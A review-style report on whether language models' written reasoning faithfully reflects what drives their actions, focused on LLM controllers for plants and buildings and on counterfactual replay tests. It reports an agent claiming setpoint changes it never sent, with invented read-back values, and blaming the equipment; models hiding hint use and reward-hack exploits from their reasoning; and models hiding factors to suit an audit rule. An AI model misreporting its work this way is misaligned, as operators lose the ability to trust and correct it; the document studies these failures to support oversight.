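$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text up to and including step } t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before step } t)$$

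In one geometry problem, the model checked its work for mistakes twice, in almost the same words. The first check had no effect, but the second found a sign error and raised the final answer's probability from about 52% to 94%. In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps changed the final answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points.

The researchers then asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best one did better than chance, but it reached only about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Specially trained judges did fairly well on reasoning that led to a wrong answer and poorly on reasoning that led to a correct one. The study did not test human readers, who may do better, but it gives no reason to assume that a supervisor can pick out the decisive sentence in a log.

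Du and colleagues also tested how a hint changed their measurement. A small model judged who was at fault in everyday disputes, and 58% of its ordinary responses contained at least one step with a large effect, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the model wrote anything, although the model still produced a full page of reasoning.

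### Tasks that need written reasoning

The evidence so far favours the sceptics, but the main reply is that most hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is C" without any working, so the hint need not appear in its working. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested what happens when a hint takes work to use. METR chose mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, then added hints ranging from the bare answer to small puzzles that encoded it. A model that then solved the problem had almost certainly used the hint.

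METR applied a looser standard than Chen and colleagues, passing a trace if it either acknowledged the clue or showed all the main steps of working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly did neither. Models often failed the stricter standard, which requires an acknowledgment, even on complex clues.

METR also built a detector, a language model that was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used the clue, and did almost as well when the clue was trivial. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not used the clue. A plant would need a lower false alarm rate. A building controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, so a 3.8% rate would produce three or four false alarms daily.

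Emmons and colleagues (2025) explain such results by distinguishing reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer from reasoning that it needs to compute one. Their experiments covered only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiments on 11 models from six families. In one of their harder hints, letters stood for numbers (A = 0, B = 1 and so on), and the correct option was given as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and gives option C.

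When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. When models followed these hints, they generally wrote out the calculation.

Whether a task needs written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models could not multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. Models usually showed their working even when they did not need to, and no model left the hint unmentioned more than 30% of the time on any task. Dhoot and Hao caution that this openness is a habit that further training could remove.

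### Agents that use tools

A plant can change while a model is reasoning about it, unlike an exam question. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies a task closer to control, in which a model moves files that may be locked. Occasional messages say that a file's lock has switched but don't give its new state. The model has to work out the state from the history, as an operator might have to work out from a log whether an interlock is active.

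Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested, broke the rule in 22.8% of the moves or deletions it attempted. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to about 2%. The benefit came from the content of the reasoning, since filler text of the same length did not reproduce it. Even an accurate table of every lock was much less effective than the model's own reasoning.

The researchers then swapped reasoning traces between two histories that differed in one lock. In 114 pairs, the model never moved the locked file when given its own reasoning, but it moved the file 43 times when given reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked. This is strong evidence that the text affected the action, and it means that a wrong or altered trace can lead directly to a forbidden command. The second model behaved similarly when the lock had never changed, but swapping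 its reasoning had little effect when the lock had changed.

Outdated notes caused a different problem. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a message announced a switch that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file 31 times when its notes were still in the prompt and 10 times when they were not. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file 21 times. An LLM controller that feeds earlier reasons into later prompts could make the same mistake, even if each reason was accurate when written.

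Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker to find where their reasoning and actions diverge. Before acting, the models stated their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the rule they were applying and their decision. The action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. An earlier method, which inferred the decision from phrases in the free text, had reported 22% to 26%, mostly because it mistakenly counted options the model had mentioned but rejected.

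The stated decision was less likely to follow from the stated rule. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%, and restated a rule that told it to raise. It then decided only to call, citing its hand's "marginal strength". Such contradictions made up a third of its classifiable errors, and 99.5% of these contradictions were too cautious. When the model was told to apply the rule mechanically, it contradicted itself in this way half as often.

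Checking whether a stated reason is consistent with the decision is useful for control because software can do it. If a controller writes that the load is 40 kW, that the second chiller should start above 25 kW, and that it will wait to start that chiller, a short program can flag the contradiction without using any information about the model's internals. Passing the check would show that the stated reason is consistent with the decision, but not that it faithfully reflects how the model reached the decision.

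### How training changes the text

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and ignores the quality of the reasoning. The evidence is mixed on how this affects the faithfulness of that reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that it made reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains then levelled off. Young reports that when training taught models to exploit a flaw in the reward, they mentioned the exploit in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty found that models trained this way had the most influential reasoning, but they also cite work by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correctness lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. These studies measure faithfulness differently, which may explain part of the conflict.

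Developers also train models to reason more briefly, because long traces are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of doing this on three models and found that it does not always make the reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor, as many researchers had feared it would. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained for reasoning from which an outside monitor can infer what the model does. On programming tasks, the trained model's reasoning more often described the method its program used. The improvement remained when the researchers removed passages where the reasoning repeated the answer.

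Training on the wording of reasons, as Xia and colleagues did with their conveyor controller, is riskier because it can make the reasons read better without making them more faithful. Prompting can't replace training either. When Basu and Chakraborty told a model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the steps mattered hardly more than before.

### A routine correction and a recovery plan

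A rule in the NIST laboratory lowers the chilled-water setpoint when a coil valve has been wide open. An LLM controller could make this correction with a single comparison, so it would not need to write out any reasoning first. The experiments on easy tasks suggest that an error in its written reasoning would rarely change the command, and that its previous command could influence the new one without appearing in the stated reason.

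METR's detector worked well even on trivial clues, but that success probably would not carry over to setpoint changes. An honest solution to a hard mathematics problem takes a long derivation, so a short trace that reaches the right number looks suspicious. Honest and false reasons for a routine setpoint change are both one sentence long, so length does not distinguish them. This limitation matters little, because an engineer can compute the correct change from the rule and compare it with the model's.

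Suppose the only running chiller fails on a hot afternoon. The controller has to estimate the cooling load, choose which zones to let warm up, start the other chiller, hold it at low capacity for three minutes and keep the building under its power limit. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the model cannot do all this without writing out its reasoning, the trace should contain the load estimate and the order of operations, and a reviewer who finds a wrong figure before the plan runs has probably found an error that would have affected the commands. The file-locking experiment supports this, since the model acted on its written reasoning even when the history contradicted it.

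Parts of the plan may still have influences that the trace doesn't show. If two zones could equally well go without cooling, the model can choose between them in one step, and a stray remark in the maintenance notes could determine which one it picks without leaving any sign in the trace. The plan may also take less reasoning than it appears to, because many plants have written recovery procedures and the model can copy one if it is in the prompt.

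A newer model might also perform internally the steps that the old one had to write out, as GPT-5.5 does with multiplication. The plant's traces would then look the same as before but contain less of the reasoning that determines the commands, so engineers would have to repeat the tests after every change of model.

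## What studies of controlled equipment found when reasons were checked

In 2026, three research groups put language models in charge of real or simulated equipment and compared what the models wrote with a log of commands, with the command printed beside the text, and with the way a simulated building responded. None of the groups changed a factor that a model had named to see whether the command would change too, so none measured faithfulness directly. They did find other faults in the text, some serious, in control tasks instead of exam questions.

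### Reports checked against a command log

In 14 live runs for *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim let LLM agents change the setpoints of a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a chamber, using the kind of equipment that serves industrial dry rooms. A rotor filled with moisture-absorbing material dries the air to a frost point near −40 °C, and a chilled-water coil and heaters then set its temperature. Several research groups use the plant every day.

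In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of humidity) of the air leaving the chamber into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. The agent could change only one setpoint per run, and nobody told it which one or what the limits were. It had to learn this from the refusals of a safety layer, software that accepts or refuses each command by fixed rules. The layer also logged every command and read back every value it wrote to the plant, which gave the researchers a record that did not depend on the agent.

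The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the temperature runs took about an hour. The safety layer accepted 36 of the 61 commands it received and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that was not open in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a single step.

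Many of the refused commands were reasonable in themselves. Eleven of them tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's operating knowledge, should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature. An agent could have written a sound reason for such a command, and an operator who judged it by that reason might have approved it.

Joo and Kim had two language models check each factual claim in the agents' text against the evidence from the same turn, meaning the prompt and the output of any tool the agent had just called. Between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run were unsupported with GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, compared with between 4% and 19% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

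Much of the difference probably comes from how often the models read plant data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in every turn, while many of GLM-5.2's unsupported claims came in turns when it called no tool. In two of GLM-5.2's runs, the test software put the current readings into every prompt and prompted the model again whenever it answered without calling a tool. In those runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without this help, although the assisted runs were also shorter.

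GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, so it graded its own claims. The other judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the runs almost identically, so favouritism is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judges agreed less on individual turns. Unsupported claims can also be true, since a reading that the agent remembered correctly from ten minutes earlier would presumably count as unsupported.

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. One of these was the run mentioned earlier, in which it was meant to warm the chamber but reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without sending a command. For four of the five changes, it also gave a read-back value, the figure a plant returns to confirm that a change has gone through. The agent twice noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant. An operator who read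 only its messages would have thought that the agent was doing its job and the equipment was faulty, and might have sent a technician to check it.

The command log exposed these false reports, but it is much less useful for finding out why an agent sent the commands it did. One night, an agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% as the dew point neared the top of the band. An auditor can confirm from the plant's records that the dew point was rising, but not that the rise caused the agent to lower the setpoint.

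### Reasons checked against the commands beside them

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models control the temperature of a box about half a metre wide with a heater and a fan. Every minute for about six hours, a model received the temperature inside the box, the temperature outside and the setpoint. It returned a short reason, followed by a heater level between 0 and 1 and an on or off command for the fan. The study is unclear about whether these runs used the physical box or a simulation.

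Qwen-3, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, performed best, missing the setpoint by 0.086 °C on average. GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral also had average errors below 1 °C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run.

The researchers then told the models that using the heater as little as possible mattered more than accuracy. Qwen-3's average error rose only to 0.098 °C. Mistral's rose to 6.5 °C, because it almost stopped heating and tried to regulate the box with the fan, which mainly cools it. With a similar instruction about the fan, Qwen-3's error was 0.104 °C.

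Østensen and colleagues compared the models' explanations on five dimensions:

- robustness to misinterpretation, meaning that the model does not confuse the effects of the heater and the fan
- coherence, meaning that the command matches the explanation
- depth, meaning that the explanation goes beyond the direction of the correction, for instance to trade-offs
- cohesiveness, meaning that it connects the error, the actuators' effects and the goal
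- temporal reasoning, meaning that it considers how the temperature will develop

Qwen-3 and GPT-4o did best overall and Gemma-3 did worst, so the quality of the explanations broadly followed the quality of control. But only the coherence score measures how well an explanation matches what the model did. The other four dimensions measure only the quality of the text, so a good textbook paragraph about heating would score well on all four.

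Østensen and colleagues judged whether the reasons and commands agreed, but agreement does not show that the reasons were faithful to the process that produced the output. They acknowledge that reasoning traces may not be faithful, and they did not test this by intervening on a reason or on a factor it named.

Their published examples include several revealing mismatches and errors:

| Model | Situation | Stated reason, in brief | Command |
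|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Exactly at the setpoint | No action is needed | Fan on |
| Gemma-3 | 2.9 °C too cold, fan use discouraged | The heater must go up | Heater off, fan on |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 °C too warm, fan use discouraged | The heater can come down slightly from 0.40 | Heater at 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 °C too warm, planning ten minutes ahead | Use the fan and cut the heater to zero | Fan on, heater at 0.50 |
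| Phi-4 Mini | 5 °C too warm | More heat will lower the temperature | Heater at full power |
| Mistral | 5 °C too cold, heater use discouraged | The fan should cool the box | Fan on, heater at 0.10 |

Each of the first four rows shows a contradiction. Østensen and colleagues write that the two strongest models' explanations always matched their actions, but the explanations in the two GPT-4o examples did not, and a short program could have caught both mismatches.

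In the last two rows, the reason and the command agree, but both are wrong. These examples would pass a coherence check, and the reasons might even be faithful. An engineer with basic physics knowledge would notice the mistake immediately, so here the stated reason is useful evidence of a fault whether or not it drove the command.

A model could control the temperature well and still explain its action inaccurately. In one step, the box was at 26.61 °C, 0.22 °C below the setpoint of 26.83 °C. Qwen-3 wrote that the box was at 26.0 °C and 0.4 °C below the setpoint, then that it was 0.2 °C below. It raised the heater from 0.10 to 0.12, a sensible correction that an operator would have had no reason to question. Control could also improve without better understanding. After Gemma-3 was instructed to spare the heater, it used the heater more and therefore tracked the temperature more closely.

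Two of the published examples also come close to a counterfactual test. In both, the box was at 25 °C and the setpoint was 30 °C, an error of 5 °C. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o set the heater to 0.80 and wrote that the error was large enough to need a higher setting. Under the prompt that discouraged use of the fan, it set the heater to 0.50 and wrote that a moderate setting was appropriate "given the significant error". Its second explanation mentions the unchanged error but not the new instruction.

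Qwen-3 also went from 0.80 to 0.50 and gave avoiding "excessive energy use" as its reason, although the new instruction concerned only the fan. With one example per prompt, ordinary variation between runs could explain both changes. Østensen and colleagues could have tested this by running each prompt many times from the same state.

### Predictions checked against a simulated building

Shioda and colleagues tested controllers in a simulated Tokyo office building where four zones share one ventilation system. Every five minutes, the controller set the four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed. The researchers used the same five summer weekdays to compare GPT-5 and a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, with a rule-based controller adapted from an ASHRAE guideline and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They tested gpt-oss-20b before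 and after extra training for this building.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Compared with rules | Time at 25–27 °C | Time at or below 1,000 ppm CO₂ | Highest CO₂ (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 417 | – | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1,083 |
| Reinforcement learning | 399 | −4.5% | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 (first of three runs) | 388 | −6.9% | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1,033 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 441 | +5.6% | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,201 |
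| gpt-oss-20b after extra training | 444 | +6.3% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 1,180 |

GPT-5 used the least electricity, saving between 6.8% and 7.4% over three runs. It also drew in about 8% less outdoor air than the rule-based controller and kept CO₂ within the limit less often, between 92.7% and 95.0% of the time. The settings may explain part of this, because GPT-5's prompt allowed brief rises to 1,050 ppm while the rules' target was 950 ppm. The reinforcement-learning controller saved less electricity but did better on temperature and CO₂, and it gives no reasons. The smaller language model did worse than the rules on every measure in the table.

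Shioda and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's logged reasoning for signs of physical misconceptions, then tested for those misconceptions separately. Citing Chen and colleagues' hint experiments, they did not treat the logged reasoning as "a faithful record of the model's computation".

The traces suggested that gpt-oss-20b could not predict what its commands would do. In one step, with a zone at exactly 1,000 ppm of CO₂, the model cut the outdoor-air damper from 0.55 to 0.05, its lowest setting. It reasoned that CO₂ had been falling by 0.4 ppm a minute and would keep falling, but that fall had happened while the damper was almost as far open as the controller could set it. In a similar step after the extra training, the model wrote, "we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay."

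For the separate test, the researchers restored the simulation to 12 saved moments. At each moment they varied the outdoor-air damper, the valve and the fan one at a time, creating one version with a lower value and one with a higher value while leaving the other six commands unchanged. This gave 36 pairs. The models had to predict the temperature and CO₂ level in every zone five minutes later for both versions. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave the higher reading to the right version, by more than 0.02 °C for temperature or 2 ppm for CO₂.

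In the main test, the models answered without writing any reasoning. GPT-5 got between 37% and 98% of the comparisons right, depending on the effect. Before its extra training, gpt-oss-20b got 1 of 183 right. In 128 of its 182 errors, it predicted the same value for both versions. For example, opening the outdoor-air damper from about 0.15 to 0.42 lowered CO₂ in one zone by 63 ppm, but the model predicted 970.15 ppm either way.

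The researchers then repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with its thinking mode enabled, so that it could write out reasoning before answering. Its scores rose sharply:

| Effect | No reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve on temperature | 0.0% | 42.1% | 48.4% |
| Fan on temperature | 2.1% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| Outdoor-air damper on CO₂ | 0.0% | 43.5% | 50.2% |
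| Fan on CO₂ | 0.0% | 60.3% | 58.6% |

The model could work out some of the answers about how the building responds when it could write out its reasoning. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that it knew nothing about this. The result fits the earlier experiments in which written reasoning mattered most on tasks that a model found hard.

The second column is the fairer guide to gpt-oss-20b as a controller, because the model also reasoned before issuing commands. Even with reasoning, its temperature predictions were less accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change, and its CO₂ predictions were only slightly more accurate than that assumption. An operator therefore has little reason to believe such a model when it writes that a command will keep CO₂ below the limit, even if it did issue the command for that reason. The results do not show how much GPT-5 would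 improve with reasoning, because the researchers tested it only without reasoning.

GPT-5 sometimes stated a forecast before acting. At 09:20 one morning, it predicted that one zone would stay between 25.8 and 26.0 °C with CO₂ below 1,000 ppm, and five minutes later the simulation showed 25.82 °C and 991 ppm. It also predicted that another zone would cool by 0.1 to 0.2 °C, but that zone cooled less. Shioda and colleagues suggest that the forecast informed the decision. It may have, but the forecast could have been just as accurate if GPT-5 had chosen its commands first and then predicted their effects. The prediction test can identify when a model lacks the knowledge its stated reasons depend on, but not whether it used the knowledge it had.

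The extra training could also have reinforced wrong reasons. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b generate 12,800 responses and rewarded each valid one according to how its command performed in the simulation. The reward applied to the entire response, so it also reinforced a false statement about a damper whenever the accompanying command performed well. The training changed little, however, and neither control nor prediction improved consistently.

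### Correct diagnoses with missing or invented causes

Language models also diagnose faults in equipment, and researchers usually score them on whether they name the right fault. In a review of heating and ventilation studies, Neubauer and colleagues describe how Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on a standard set of air-handler faults. Its accuracy rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%, and it stayed above 98% on air-handler data from another source. But the model needed separate training for chillers and for the boxes that regulate airflow to individual rooms.

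The need to retrain suggests that the model had learned which patterns of readings go with which labels more than why a fault produces those readings, though accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this. Neubauer and colleagues list inconsistent reasoning despite high accuracy as a recurring failure in the studies they reviewed. They also warn that a model trained on chillers and air handlers could give plausible but physically wrong explanations of faults in heat pumps, which behave differently when they defrost or run at part load.

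Another study in the review shows that a model can score well on fault detection without giving any causal account. Langer and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect faults in simulated data. It scored between 82% and 99% on a measure that combines missed faults with false alarms, but when used as a classifier, it outputs only a label.

Joo and Kim's experiments show that scoring only the label can hide differences in the rest of the diagnosis. Before the live runs, the researchers tested four open-weight models on recorded data from the plant, including four real incidents, and graded the parts of each diagnosis separately. In one incident, a humidity reading stuck at 0% triggered a series of shutdowns. When the prompt contained the lesson operators had drawn from it, the models earned full marks for naming the trigger. When the lesson was only in a searchable journal,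 which the models seldom opened, they earned a third of the marks. They avoided the most tempting misdiagnosis in every trial under both conditions, so a score based only on that would have shown no difference.

Joo and Kim did change an input and observe the effect, so their experiment shows that the lesson influenced the diagnoses. It does not show whether the models' explanations were faithful, because they did not compare the explanations with that effect.

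In another incident, the unit's automatic control stopped the drying rotor twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault. In one trial, GLM-5.2 had only the names of the measured points to go on and made up a meaning for the unit's status code. It still avoided blaming a fault because it checked the record of control actions. A grader who marked only the conclusion would have passed this answer. An engineer who trusted the invented meaning could misread the same code later.

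### Explanations of controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The Hewlett Packard Enterprise examples showed how an LLM can misexplain a neural controller when it sees only the readings and commands. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) cites more general tests by Lu and colleagues, in which LLMs also struggled to infer from a trained controller's behaviour alone how it makes decisions.

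Belouadah and colleagues gave the LLM more help by including in each prompt a list of how much each input had contributed to the controller's decision. They calculated these contributions with integrated gradients, a method that moves the inputs from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each one along the way. They trained controllers for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and had LLMs explain 15 decisions from each.

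Experts scored every explanation from 0 to 2 on soundness and fidelity. Soundness is whether the explanation gets the physics right and shows how the action serves the controller's goal, and fidelity is whether it names the inputs that contributed most according to the list. The scores below are for the harder task, landing the spacecraft, with one attempt per explanation.

| Model | Soundness | Fidelity |
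|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The top two are reasoning models, and all of these models are now old. GPT-4o did much better on the pole task, scoring 1.78 on both measures, so an LLM that explains a simple controller well may fail on a more complicated one. Letting GPT-4o criticise and revise its explanations raised its scores for the spacecraft to 1.84 and 1.69. Training Llama on 500 o1-preview explanations per task raised its scores to 1.90 and 1.81.

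Experts cannot rate every explanation that a working plant would produce, so Belouadah and colleagues also tried three LLMs as judges. The judges' majority verdict matched the experts' soundness score 76% of the time and their fidelity score 72% of the time. The experts gave the top score of 2 in 70% to 75% of cases, so a judge that always gave a 2 would have matched them almost as often. Agreement corrected for chance was still moderate to good, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

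The fidelity score can detect when an explanation omits an important input, which a check against the plant's readings would miss. But the LLM's prompt included the list of important inputs it was scored against, so a perfect score shows only that the LLM used the list correctly. If the list is wrong about what drove the network, a faithful summary will be wrong too, and the score won't detect the error.

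The scoring can also penalize accurate explanations of bad decisions, because an explanation that scores zero for soundness automatically scores zero for fidelity. Suppose a badly trained controller fires the left engine in response to a reading that has nothing to do with landing. An accurate explanation could not show how the action helped the spacecraft land, so it might score zero on both measures, even though it would tell an engineer what to fix.

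## How to test whether a stated factor drove an action

The counterfactual test used in the hint experiments also works on a plant's LLM controller. It requires a way to send the model the same input many times without its commands reaching the equipment, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### The procedure

1. Save the complete input behind the decision, with the model version and settings.
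2. Define the action, for example "lowers the chilled-water setpoint by at least 0.2 °C". An engineer who does this after seeing the results may pick the definition that gives the expected answer.
3. Replay the unchanged input many times and count how often the model takes the action.
4. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and replay the new input as many times.
5. Compare the two rates.

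The effect of factor $j$ is the resulting change in the probability of the action:

$$E_j = P(a \mid x) - P(a \mid x_{j \to v})$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ is the original input, and $x_{j \to v}$ is the same input with factor $j$ set to $v$. The effect depends on $v$. Lowering a humidity reading from 80% to 78% may not change the command even if lowering it to 50% would.

Replaying each version once is not enough, because a model with random output can give different answers to the same input. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives two ways to find the probabilities of those answers. The engineer can run the model often enough to estimate them or, with access to its code, read them directly after a single run. The second method is simplest for a controller that outputs only a command. If the model reasons first, the command's probability depends on the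 reasoning written in that run, so the engineer still has to run the model many times.

Replays with unchanged input are also needed, to measure how often the model's action varies by chance. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) defines a factor's influence as the share of replacements that change the model's original answer. This definition works for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. But if a controller repeats its action in only 90% of unchanged replays, a replacement that had no effect would still show a 10% influence.

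### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An LLM controller lowers a chilled-water setpoint and gives the reason "because humidity is rising". Electricity is also cheap at the time. An engineer replays the saved input 20 times unchanged, then 20 times with humidity held flat, then 20 times with the usual electricity price in place of the low one.

| Version of the input | Replays that lower the setpoint | Effect of the factor | Approximate 95% interval |
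|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 (90%) | – | – |
| Humidity held flat | 17 of 20 (85%) | 5 points | −15 to 25 points |
| Low price removed | 5 of 20 (25%) | 65 points | 42 to 88 points |

With $\hat p_0$ for the rate in the unchanged replays, $\hat p_1$ for the rate after the change and $n$ for the number of replays of each, the interval is

$$(\hat p_0 - \hat p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}}$$

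This gives 0.05 ± 0.20 for humidity and 0.65 ± 0.23 for price. The formula is rough with only 20 replays and rates close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives −0.17 to 0.27 for humidity and 0.35 to 0.81 for price, so the conclusions stay the same.

The price clearly mattered, so the engineer can say that the stated reason omitted the main driver. The evidence on humidity is much weaker. It is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of about 25 points, which would mean that rising humidity changes one decision in four, so the engineer can't say that humidity was irrelevant. Narrowing the humidity interval to about 5 points either way would take roughly 335 replays of each version. That is about 22 minutes of computing at two seconds per decision, the speed of the chiller controller mentioned earlier.

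The table also shows that cheap electricity was nearly always enough for the model to lower the setpoint, even when humidity was not rising. In the replays where humidity was rising but the price was not low, the model lowered the setpoint only five times, so rising humidity was not usually enough by itself.

The reasons the model gives in the altered replays are also useful evidence. If it still writes that humidity is rising when the input shows it flat, the reason is false. If it takes the same action but cites another factor, such as occupancy, the action probably doesn't depend much on which reason the model gives.

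### Looking for both kinds of error

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change exactly when that change altered the decision. An explanation can fail this test by leaving out a factor that had a strong effect or by citing one that had no effect. The first error hides a fault, like the broken outdoor sensor in the earlier example, and the second sends the engineer to inspect the wrong instrument.

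Testing only the factors that a model cites can't reveal the ones it omits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small reasoning model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In all 30 responses it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. This was enough to show that the reasoning had left out the main cause, without a test of the show's fame. A building controller's prompt also lists zones and sensors in some order, and few engineers would think of that order as a factor.

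Karvonen and colleagues found such cases with an automated pipeline. A language model reads 30 responses to each prompt, flags an unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling new responses in each. A separate model then judges how well the experiments support the proposed cause. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a plant could afford one for every unusual command.

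If developers train or select a model on the test results, the choice of factors to test can also affect what the model reports. Zhang and colleagues analysed a scheme in which a model scores each factor's importance and the auditor mostly checks the factors with high scores. Each check penalises the model for random error in the estimate, even when its report is accurate, so the model can do best by reporting that nothing mattered, which leaves the auditor nothing to check. A bonus for every reported factor creates the opposite problem by rewarding the model for listing factors that had no effect. When the researchers explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully, depending on the audit rule. The remedy is to reserve some tests for factors chosen regardless of the report.

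An engineer who tests 20 factors that have no effect should still expect about one false alarm, where a 95% interval excludes zero by chance. A model's output may also shift for no apparent reason when the wording changes. Karvonen and colleagues discarded such cases from their evaluation, such as when a small edit to a prompt changed a story's protagonist from Sarah to Anna. A plant's test should therefore include an edit that ought not to matter, such as rewording a heading, to measure how much the rate changes from wording alone.

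### Where replays mislead

Many plant readings are physically coupled. If the engineer holds the humidity reading flat, the dew point and the coil valve positions in the same input may still show that the air is getting wetter. The model could rely on those instead, and humidity would wrongly look irrelevant. Changing all the coupled readings together avoids this, but it measures the effect of the whole group rather than of the one sensor the model named.

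Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes when either one is enough to produce the action. If high humidity and cheap electricity would each have lowered the setpoint, removing either one would leave the action rate unchanged, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The method can also double-count causes that act together. In Karvonen and colleagues' main example, a model misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min" in about 87% of responses. Renaming only "max" cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only "min" cut it to about 7%, because the error mostly occurred when both names were present. These drops of about 70 and 80 points add up to more than 87, so they can't be independent shares of the total.

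Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing factors one at a time cannot detect such interactions, and that testing every combination takes too long. Ten factors have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. At 20 replays each and two seconds per replay, testing the pairs takes half an hour and testing every combination takes more than 11 hours. A workable compromise is to test only the pairs that an engineer has physical reasons to suspect.

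The saved input may be missing some of the context. A hosted service may add instructions, and the software may have inserted an old maintenance note or the controller's previous stated reason. If the prompt still contains an earlier reason that cites rising humidity, flattening the sensor reading has not removed the factor. The baseline replays can partly check for missing context. If the model repeats its original action in only 2 of 20 replays, either the original was a rare draw or something that influenced it is absent from the replay. The provider may also have replaced the model since the decision, in which case the replays test the new model and provide little evidence about the old one.

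An edited input may describe conditions that could not occur together, such as heavy rain, a wet cooling coil and dry air. The model's response to it may not match its behaviour in service. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an earlier method for editing one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. They instead compared real or realistic records that differed in at most two features. An engineer can do something similar by searching the plant historian for moments that closely resemble the one in question. Real moments seldom differ in exactly one reading, however, so this test is more realistic but isolates a single factor less cleanly. If both kinds of test give the same answer, the evidence is much stronger.

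### Edits to the reasoning trace

Rerunning the model with a changed input measures a factor's total effect on the command, whether or not that effect passes through the reasoning the model writes beforehand. To test whether the written reasoning affects the command, researchers edit it and let the model continue from there.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) used such edits to measure faithfulness. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question in steps, a critic model rewrote the first step to contradict the original, and the agent continued from the rewritten step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored how similar the old and new answers were. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same, and reported violations in 77% of audits overall, with rates of 96% on science, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on mathematics.

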